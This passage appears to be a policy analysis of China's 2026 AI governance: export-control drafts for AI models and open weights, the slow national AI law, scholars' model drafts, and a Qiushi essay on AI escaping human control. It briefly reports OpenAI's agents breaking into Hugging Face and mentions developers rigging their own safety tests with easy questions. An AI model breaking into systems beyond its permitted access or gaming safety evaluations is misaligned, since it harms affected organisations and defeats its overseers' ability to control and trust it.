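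| A light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls | Little, unless the user accepts updates |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic | Much the same as online |
| A customer's servers abroad | Licence | Whatever the contract and technical access allow |
| New open release | Automatic licence | Publish a better version |

The draft's treatment of online access makes sense for safety, since the developer keeps control of the model, but its treatment of open releases does not. A Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers would need a licence, which officials could refuse. If the company published the same model for everyone, it would receive a licence automatically, and both the bank and any criminal group could download the model.

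### Registration since October

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised list comes into force, exporters must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers exports that were in progress on 16 October, and MOFCOM can add other cases.

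Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The main details they submit are the identities of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement does not list safety test results among these details. It also does not forbid exports during this period, so officials learn about deals through registration but gain no new grounds to refuse them.

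The registration duty has not stopped open releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the duty began. The article calls this an approval, but the announcement provides only for registration. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was also available for download by that date, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

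### How far the plans softened before publication

The October draft is milder than the strictest ideas discussed over the summer. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The draft does not restrict online access and makes open release easy.

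Companies had asked for restraint, warning that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the adoption of Chinese technology abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. MOFCOM says that it and MOST worked with the ministries in charge of the affected industries and took full account of leading companies' views before publishing the draft.

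This looks like bargaining before the public saw a text. The NDRC took part in the talks and the concession on open source serves its interest, but no published source shows that it asked for the concession, which the companies also wanted. The stricter ideas were only options that people described to reporters, so MOFCOM may never have favoured them.

### Misuse, protection or leverage

MOFCOM puts preventing misuse first. Its spokesperson said that technology for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and would threaten China and other countries if non-state groups obtained it. The spokesperson also mentioned keeping AI under human control. The proposed export ban on certain pathogen-handling technologies has a similar purpose, but it is in the biomedical part of the list and does not cover AI models that give advice on pathogens.

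If adopted, the entries on malicious code and software flaws would place dangerous cyber capabilities under a binding control, which the CAC's rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI do not. But an export control only keeps a technology from leaving the country. It would not require Chinese developers to test their models or stop people in China from misusing them.

The ban's effect on general models is also unclear, and the ministry's answers do not resolve it. If "malicious code generation" covers only specialised tools, a published general model without its safeguards might still produce much of the same code. If it also covers general models that can write such code, the ban conflicts with the promise of automatic licences for open releases.

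Protecting Chinese technology explains more of the list than preventing misuse does. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions solar panel production and designs for stacked AI chips, which have little to do with misuse. Analysts quoted there want to keep core technologies from flowing abroad. The duty to register changes of ownership also fits the summer talks, in which regulators asked companies how to keep the West from acquiring advanced technology and leading start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

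Publishing a model's parameters gives away the finished model, but it does not reveal all the data and methods behind it. OODA Loop reports that MOFCOM discussed limits on sending key training data overseas. A government could therefore let companies publish their models while protecting the means of building them.

The argument that the draft is meant as leverage against the United States rests mainly on timing and precedent. The draft appeared about three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington. Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its models, though it is not doing so. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), thought the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and might lead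 Washington to retaliate.

China has used the list at a tense moment before. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that MOFCOM added personalised recommendation technology in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an executive order directed at TikTok, whose main asset was such an algorithm. A December 2022 draft proposed relaxing some of the AI entries.

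MOFCOM calls the 2026 revision routine and denies that it targets any country. The talks began in June, so the September visit cannot have prompted them. Any leverage would be limited to future models, because foreign users can keep the ones they have. Still, officials could later tighten an automatic licensing procedure. MOFCOM also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July. A preference based on membership is hard to explain as a safety measure.

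Protection best explains the list as a whole, and misuse best explains a few of its entries. Leverage may be more a welcome result than the original aim. None of the three fully explains the automatic licence for open releases, which mainly benefits the companies and serves the government's wish for Chinese models to be widely used.

### Developers' own restraint

Some developers have begun to limit their own releases. In a staged release, a company first gives a model to a small group or offers it only online, and publishes the parameters after testing. This gives testers time to find problems while the company can still withhold the parameters.

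The public record of this practice in China is short and recent. Ma, who reported DeepSeek's release policy and MiniMax's decision to withhold some of M4's abilities, also listed delays in publishing parameters among the companies' new precautions.

These steps address the release itself, which the export draft barely covers. But they are voluntary, and a company under pressure from a rival could shorten the delay. MiniMax's approach also depends on outsiders being unable to restore the missing abilities through further training. Delay can also serve commercial aims, since a company can sell access to its best model before publishing it.

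### What a final list would reveal

No final list is known as of early December 2026. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the public could comment until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, only the registration duty applies.

Changes to five provisions would help to show whose interests prevailed. The table is an inference from the provisions' likely effects.

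| Provision in the draft | Change that would favour safety | Change that would favour industry |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic licence for open releases | Licence only after tests for dangerous capabilities | No licence needed |
| Limit of 2 trillion parameters | A test of capability in place of size, or alongside it | A higher limit |
| Malicious code and software flaws | Clear coverage of general models with these abilities | Specialised tools only |
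| Exemption for public technology | New, more capable versions need their own review | Later versions share the exemption |
| Installation on customers' servers | Licence depends on safeguards and monitoring | Automatic licence for most customers |

Making the text stricter would not always improve safety. If MOFCOM extended the controls to online access, it would gain leverage over foreign users but restrict the form of release that developers can supervise best. Refusing licences for open models would reduce misuse abroad, but MOFCOM might do so to protect Chinese technology.

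A testing requirement for open releases would be the clearest gain for safety. It would also force the agencies to cooperate, because MOFCOM controls the licence, while the institutes that test models belong mostly to the CAC, the MIIT and the research system. The NDRC and the companies would have good reason to resist, because even a short test would delay each release. They could cite scholars' drafts of the national AI law, which favour lighter duties for open-source developers.

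## The national AI law, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would work on a national AI law. By early December 2026 the government had published no draft and had not said which agency was writing one, so the only public full drafts come from legal scholars. Official plans changed from an "AI Law" to vaguer "legislative work" in 2025, then returned to the idea of a comprehensive law in 2026.

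### What a law could settle

The agencies cannot appoint a lead regulator themselves, because their rules rank equally. A law can make one body the coordinator, as the Personal Information Protection Law does for the CAC on privacy. An AI law could give that role to the CAC, the NDRC or a new agency.

A law could also cover models before their release. The 2023 rule excludes research and internal use, and the agencies would need a basis in higher law to require permits or make developers test for dangerous capabilities. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule cannot create a licence, which may be why the CAC's registry is formally a filing system, however strictly officials run it.

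The third limit is on penalties. The State Council caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where the violation harms people's lives, health or financial security. The 2026 rule on AI companions already sets its fines at both maximums. The Personal Information Protection Law, by contrast, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's annual turnover.

An administrative regulation from the State Council could do part of what a national AI law would do, since it can create licences and divide tasks among ministries. The government therefore has this option if a law proves too difficult.

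### From an "AI Law" to "legislative work"

An announcement of this kind does not guarantee a law. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a government office asked scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) to work on a privacy law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

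Expectations for the AI law were higher at first. According to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, several sources suggested a first draft might appear in late 2024. The State Council's plan for 2024 still mentioned submitting a draft AI Law to the legislature, but the legislature's plan that year referred only to "legislative projects" on the healthy development of AI.

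In May 2025 the State Council dropped the title as well. Its new plan used the phrase "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", which *AI Safety in China #21* describes as an apparent step back. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' drafts, disagreed, arguing in two newspaper essays that the government had turned to a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws, issuing small regulations quickly, and building towards a comprehensive law later. Her example was the Road Traffic Safety Law, which could cover assisted driving.

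After the change, the government no longer promised a single AI statute, but it still seemed to want more law on AI. In the same month, the State Council's information office published a white paper on national security that called for faster AI-related legislation and for systems to supervise and evaluate AI safety.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The first result of the new approach came on 28 October 2025, when the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. The draft that the Standing Committee first discussed that September dealt mainly with penalties and had no such article. The article first appeared at the second reading in October. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026.

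*AI Safety in China #23* summarises what the new Article 20 commits the state to do:

- support AI research and the supply of data and computing power
- improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision
- use AI and other new technology to manage cybersecurity

The article's commitments all fall on the state, so a company cannot violate it. It does not require developers to test models, report incidents or keep a human in control. Legislators also put it in the chapter on support and promotion, separate from the duties of network operators. Concordia AI therefore treats it as a policy signal.

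Zhi Zhenfeng, a law scholar at CASS, gives the article more weight. He told Legal Daily (法治日报) in July 2026 that it provides a solid legal basis for the healthy development of AI and for making it trustworthy, reliable and controllable. The two readings are compatible. The article gives regulators a sentence to cite when they write rules on AI risk, which they did not have before. But a general instruction to "strengthen" supervision probably would not support a costly new duty.

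No published record shows who asked for the late addition. It covers computing power, ethics and safety supervision, which involve the work of the NDRC, the MIIT, the MOST and the CAC. It gives none of them the lead, so they could easily agree to it.

### The revival of 2026

Officials began referring to a comprehensive AI law again in the spring. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* reports that Zhao Leji, the legislature's chairman, promised more research on AI legislation at its annual session in March. On 11 May the State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee published their plans for the year. The State Council now aimed to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. It also planned faster work on laws covering data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and supply chains, according to MLex's *China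 State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

The Standing Committee was less hurried. Its plan (全国人大常委会, 2026) puts the AI law in a category of preparatory projects, below the 34 bills listed for the year (15 already under consideration and 19 new). "Relevant parties" are to do the research and drafting, and the committee will consider the results "as circumstances require". Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) began its account of the committee's agenda with road safety, teachers, social assistance, health care and child care.

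The NDRC then became the law's most visible supporter. At a press conference on 31 July, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, spoke of a dynamic balance between development and safety and said the commission would speed up work on the AI Law (TMTPost, 钛媒体). He also wanted monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI risks (ITHome, IT之家). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI (Caixin).

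The State Council restored the word "comprehensive" to its plan two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in did not put the law back on the agenda. It may have given the NDRC another reason to speak about risk that month.

### Who is drafting it and how far it has got

Official documents do not identify a drafter. They show several bodies with a claim on the law, and each describes its task differently.

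| Body | Public position in 2026 | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC | Will speed up the AI Law (July) and "basic, comprehensive" legislation (November) | It takes part, but no document names it as drafter |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office is the CAC | Lists AI among subjects for "basic legislation" (October) | The CAC's side of the system also claims the subject |
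| Ministry of Justice | Will speed up "research" on comprehensive legislation (May) | It expects a role, probably legal review |
| NPC Standing Committee | Preparatory project without a date (May) | It had no bill before it when it published the plan |

The October document is the national plan for information technology for 2026 to 2030. The Beijing News (新京报) report shows that the cyberspace commission put AI under internet legislation, next to telecoms, cybercrime and online abuse. The NDRC discusses the same law alongside innovation, applications and the growth of AI companies. The law could extend the CAC's existing filing and assessment system if the commission's view prevailed, but would more likely begin with data, computing power and industrial support under the NDRC's.

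The cyberspace commission would have had little need to claim AI legislation in October if everyone had already accepted the NDRC's leadership. But these statements do not prove that the two bodies are rivals. Both could belong to one drafting group, and the party's plans often repeat each other's goals.

The best indication of progress comes from remarks by the justice ministry, which normally reviews government bills before the State Council sends them to the legislature. On 27 May its vice-minister, Wu Zeng, listed laws and regulations whose drafting the ministry had led, but mentioned AI only among subjects for further research, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻). On 16 September another vice-minister reported that the ministry had finished reviewing 37 projects that year. Qi (齐, 2026), in *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目*, mentions a finance law and the road traffic revision among the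 bills already before the Standing Committee, but no AI law.

The law therefore appears to be still in research and early drafting. Wang's remark in November that the government would "systematically sum up" its experience of AI governance fits that stage. A bill would need legal review, the State Council's approval and, normally, three readings in the Standing Committee. The committee's plan leaves room to add bills that carry out the leadership's decisions, so the committee can move faster if the party wants it to.

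### Three expert drafts

Scholars began writing model laws soon after the 2023 announcement. These texts have no official status, but they show which duties Chinese legal experts consider realistic, and their drafters advise officials.

| Draft | Date and form | Main control on risky AI |
|---|---|---|
| CASS, led by Zhou Hui | Version 1.0 in August 2023, 2.0 in April 2024, 3.0 in March 2025; about 30 pages | Permits for anything on a "negative list" |
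| China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), led by Zhang Linghan | March 2024; about 30 pages | Extra duties for "critical" AI |
| Nanjing University, led by Chen Kun | April 2026; 13 pages | Banned uses and a list of high-risk activities, with details left to later rules |

Zhejiang University published a fourth proposal in October 2026, which Caixin also covered.

**The lead agency.** The CASS draft would create a state body responsible for regulating AI. This would directly address the problem of divided authority, but it is difficult to negotiate because every existing regulator could lose work to the new body. The Nanjing draft leaves much more to departmental regulations, which would keep the present agencies involved. A short law of that kind is easier to agree on but could preserve the overlaps between the agencies.

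**Licensing.** The CASS negative list is the strictest tool in any of the three. A company would need a government permit before it developed or released a listed system. Regulators would draw up the list by weighing AI's importance to the economy and society against the harm it might do to national security, the public interest and people's rights. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina's forum, pointed out that the first version did not say how officials would compile the list or how permits would relate to MOST's ethics reviews. The list's scope would determine whether most frontier models were exempt from permits or a government office controlled the pace of Chinese AI development.

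**General-purpose models.** The first CASS version gave developers of foundation models a duty of their own. Each year, an independent body with mostly external members would have to publish a "social responsibility report" on the developer. An annual report is a weak check on a model that changes every few months, but outsiders would at least see inside the company. The CUPL draft classifies foundation models as "critical" AI if they exceed certain levels of computing power, parameters or use. The Nanjing draft instead gives separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users.

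**Open source.** All this would matter little for Chinese models if the law did not cover published weights. The third CASS version defines open-source AI and rewards open release by letting developers train open models on copyrighted online material unless the owner opts out. Zhang's draft also supports open source, but in May 2025 she and a colleague, He Jiaxin, proposed strict conditions for exempting a model from duties such as algorithm filing. The developer would have to be non-profit, release more than the weights, publish a risk assessment and fix flaws that users report.

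Few leading Chinese developers would meet those conditions, since most earn money from their models and many publish little beyond the weights. Zhang's proposal is therefore much narrower than a general exemption. Zhou and Zhang later co-wrote an article in *Science* with experts from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They praised China's light treatment of open models but recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier ones.

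**Catastrophic risk.** The CASS draft requires human control over AI through supervision and technical means, including when a system acts autonomously. Article 25 of the Nanjing draft prohibits uses that harm national security, assist terrorism, carry out large-scale surveillance or manipulate minors. Article 26 treats AI as high-risk if it affects life and safety, runs critical infrastructure, or could cause systemic risk through its capacity for mass dissemination, deep synthesis or "social mobilization". The last three criteria resemble the CAC's existing rules on deepfakes and algorithms. Concordia AI's summary of the two articles mentions neither weapons design nor loss of control.

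The two drafts would treat the earlier example, a model that finds software flaws and gives expert help with pathogens, differently. Under the CASS draft, the company would need a permit before training the model if the list included those capabilities. Under the Nanjing draft, officials could classify the work as a high-risk activity because it threatens life, but the company's practical duties would depend on regulations that the same agencies would still have to negotiate.

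### What changed between the CASS versions

The CASS team kept its licensing system in all three versions, although the government was becoming friendlier to industry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* compares the third version with the first two. Article 70, the most useful safety addition, protects employees who report major dangers or the deliberate distortion of a safety assessment. An employee may be the only person able to show that a company wrote easy questions for its own safety tests.

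The team also required ethics reviews in public bodies that research, supply or use AI. Another new article requires the government to evaluate its AI policies and to change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety. Like the NDRC's policy-consistency evaluation, that clause could be used to weaken safety rules or to strengthen them. Concordia AI judged that the third version did not greatly refine the safety provisions, perhaps because the scholars thought the earlier ones sufficient.

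Zhou, the drafter most concerned about extinction, has since gone further than his own draft. In an essay that Concordia AI covered in late 2025, he argued that future superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. But he described this "safety valve" as a further measure to take after the comprehensive law had passed.

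### Whether the time is ripe

Zhi makes the fullest case for waiting. He argues that AI is used in very different industries, so rules for each field can be precise, while a law that covers everything may be reduced to general principles. Meanwhile, legislators can learn from court cases and local laws. He says they should first understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how well existing rules work. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) made the same argument to foreign readers.

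Concordia AI found blunter views in two state media articles in April 2026, which called conditions "not ripe" or a systematic law "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The local experiments that Zhi mentions are under way. In October the Xinhua magazine Outlook (瞭望) described local AI laws as pathfinders for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety.

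Zhou replies that the piecemeal system already works badly because it is fragmented, poorly coordinated and unclear about who has authority. He also argues against developing AI first and regulating it later, because he considers the risks systemic and thinks they require early intervention. He thinks a law would also give China more influence over international rules, but concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether one is needed.

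Chen Kun's Nanjing draft addresses the complaint about rigidity in another way. Chen had proposed four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The April text is the first of the four. Technical details would go in instruments that agencies can change quickly. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, likewise told Legal Daily that a law should focus on the values everyone must consider and on who decides what, by which procedure. Legislators can settle those questions without predicting the next model.

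The argument for field-by-field rules is persuasive for driverless cars and medical software, where a regulator can learn from many small failures, but much weaker for frontier models. A general-purpose model is used in hospitals, banks and factories at once, so each industry's regulator sees only the uses in its own industry. A model that a company uses only for internal research may have no industry regulator. Waiting for court cases also makes sense only if the first serious accidents are small enough to learn from.

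Zhi's caution reflects his priorities for the next three to five years: clearer rights to training data, clearer liability, and a higher legal status for algorithm filing and safety assessment. The higher legal status would strengthen the existing system by raising the penalties for failing a test, but it would not extend the test to dangerous capabilities.

### Why it has taken so long

Economic caution is the explanation that best fits the official wording. Since 2024, at least one plan each year has tied the law to the "healthy development" of AI, and the State Council dropped the title "AI Law" when the economy was weak and DeepSeek's success had raised hopes for the industry. The headline of Zhi's interview was about putting innovation and development first. However, caution alone does not explain the revival a year later, unless officials had come to believe that a law could help the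 industry by settling disputes over data and liability.

Scholars publicly attribute the law's delay to technical uncertainty, and this explanation is partly convincing. A law drafted in 2023 would have focused on chatbots and missed the agents that now dominate official warnings. But the government has become more willing to legislate since then, even though the technology has changed even faster. Uncertainty also didn't stop agencies from issuing rules on deepfakes and generative AI within months of a public controversy.

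The evidence for a turf conflict is the thinnest. It consists of overlapping public claims by the NDRC and the cyberspace commission, Zhou's complaint about unclear authority, and the fact that a lead regulator would gain at other agencies' expense. The legislature's not naming a drafter proves little, because its plan names no drafter for any bill. No leaked comment, published interview or official describes a quarrel over the AI law.

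The road traffic revision offers a suggestive comparison, though. It was on the Standing Committee's list of new bills in May and before the committee by September, and Zhang had cited the road traffic law as a place to regulate assisted driving. The police have an obvious claim to road safety, the dangers are familiar and clear rules would bring large economic benefits. No agency has such an obvious claim to AI, and its dangers are less familiar. All three causes would therefore slow the AI law, and they reinforce one another, since an agency that wants to protect its position can always cite uncertainty or the needs of industry.

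Economic caution probably explains the retreat of 2025, though officials could cite uncertainty as a respectable reason for it. Disputes over authority are more likely to matter from now on. Officials didn't have to choose a lead regulator while they were only doing research, but when they write the bill they must either name one or deliberately leave the question open.

### What the NDRC's role implies

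An AI law shaped by the NDRC would almost certainly contain strong promotion clauses. In Jiang's July remarks, the law came after innovation, applications and support for companies. The commission's international action plan of the same month, which Yicai (第一财经) published in full, follows a similar order. Its first three subjects are data, computing power and open-source sharing, and cooperation on safety is seventh of eight. The safety part covers misuse, cyber threats and research on making AI easier to explain, but does not mention catastrophic risk.

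A strict licensing system is therefore unlikely to survive, because requiring a permit before development would slow the activity that the NDRC wants to expand. Lighter duties are more plausible, such as safety standards, incident reports and a risk grade that determines how much testing a model needs.

The NDRC's leadership could still help frontier safety in two ways. First, Wang's promise of standards for the "whole life cycle", if taken literally, would cover training and internal testing, which the 2023 rule leaves out. Standards are weaker than statutory duties, but a law could make some of them compulsory. Second, the NDRC has long planned computing infrastructure, so it is well placed to know who can train the largest models, whereas the CAC mainly deals with developers when they offer a service to the public.

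The NDRC runs no tests of its own, so it might also assign dangerous-capability tests to whichever institute does them best. It has published nothing showing that it intends to.

### The Qiushi essay on AI escaping human control

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan (青原, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It also refers to criminals' use of AI in 2026 to carry out automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities.

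The journal's website had raised a similar concern in July, in a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言) on the Hugging Face intrusion. Zhong called loss of control a "real" risk and urged leading companies to fit their models with guardrails. He or she blamed the incident on America's light regulation, but also criticised Europe's strict approach as bad for innovation and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. The November essay put a stronger version of the concern into the printed journal, which party officials treat as a guide to approved thinking.

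The essay, however, is about international governance. Its remedies, which Qiushi's website republished separately on 27 November, repeat the formula of Xi's Shanghai speech. Qing wants "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also reasonable room for industry to experiment, and recommends that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not discuss the national AI law, name a responsible agency or propose a duty for Chinese developers.

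Both sides of the debate over timing can therefore use it. Supporters of a law can ask why a danger to human survival should be left to voluntary frameworks. Opponents can point to Qing's argument that AI changes too quickly for traditional methods of assessment and that its governance must stay flexible. That argument also counts against relying on a single test before release, since a developer may not know what an agent can do until it has been running for some time.

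For the law, the essay mainly reinforces the effect of Xi's speech, which made the principle of human control hard to oppose but left agencies free to resist particular duties. An official draft now looks likely to include that principle, as well as a state duty to monitor risks, which the Cybersecurity Law already contains. Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities before release are much less certain, and a power to halt training is even less certain, because either would need an agency able to carry it out and willing to defend it against the NDRC's growth targets.
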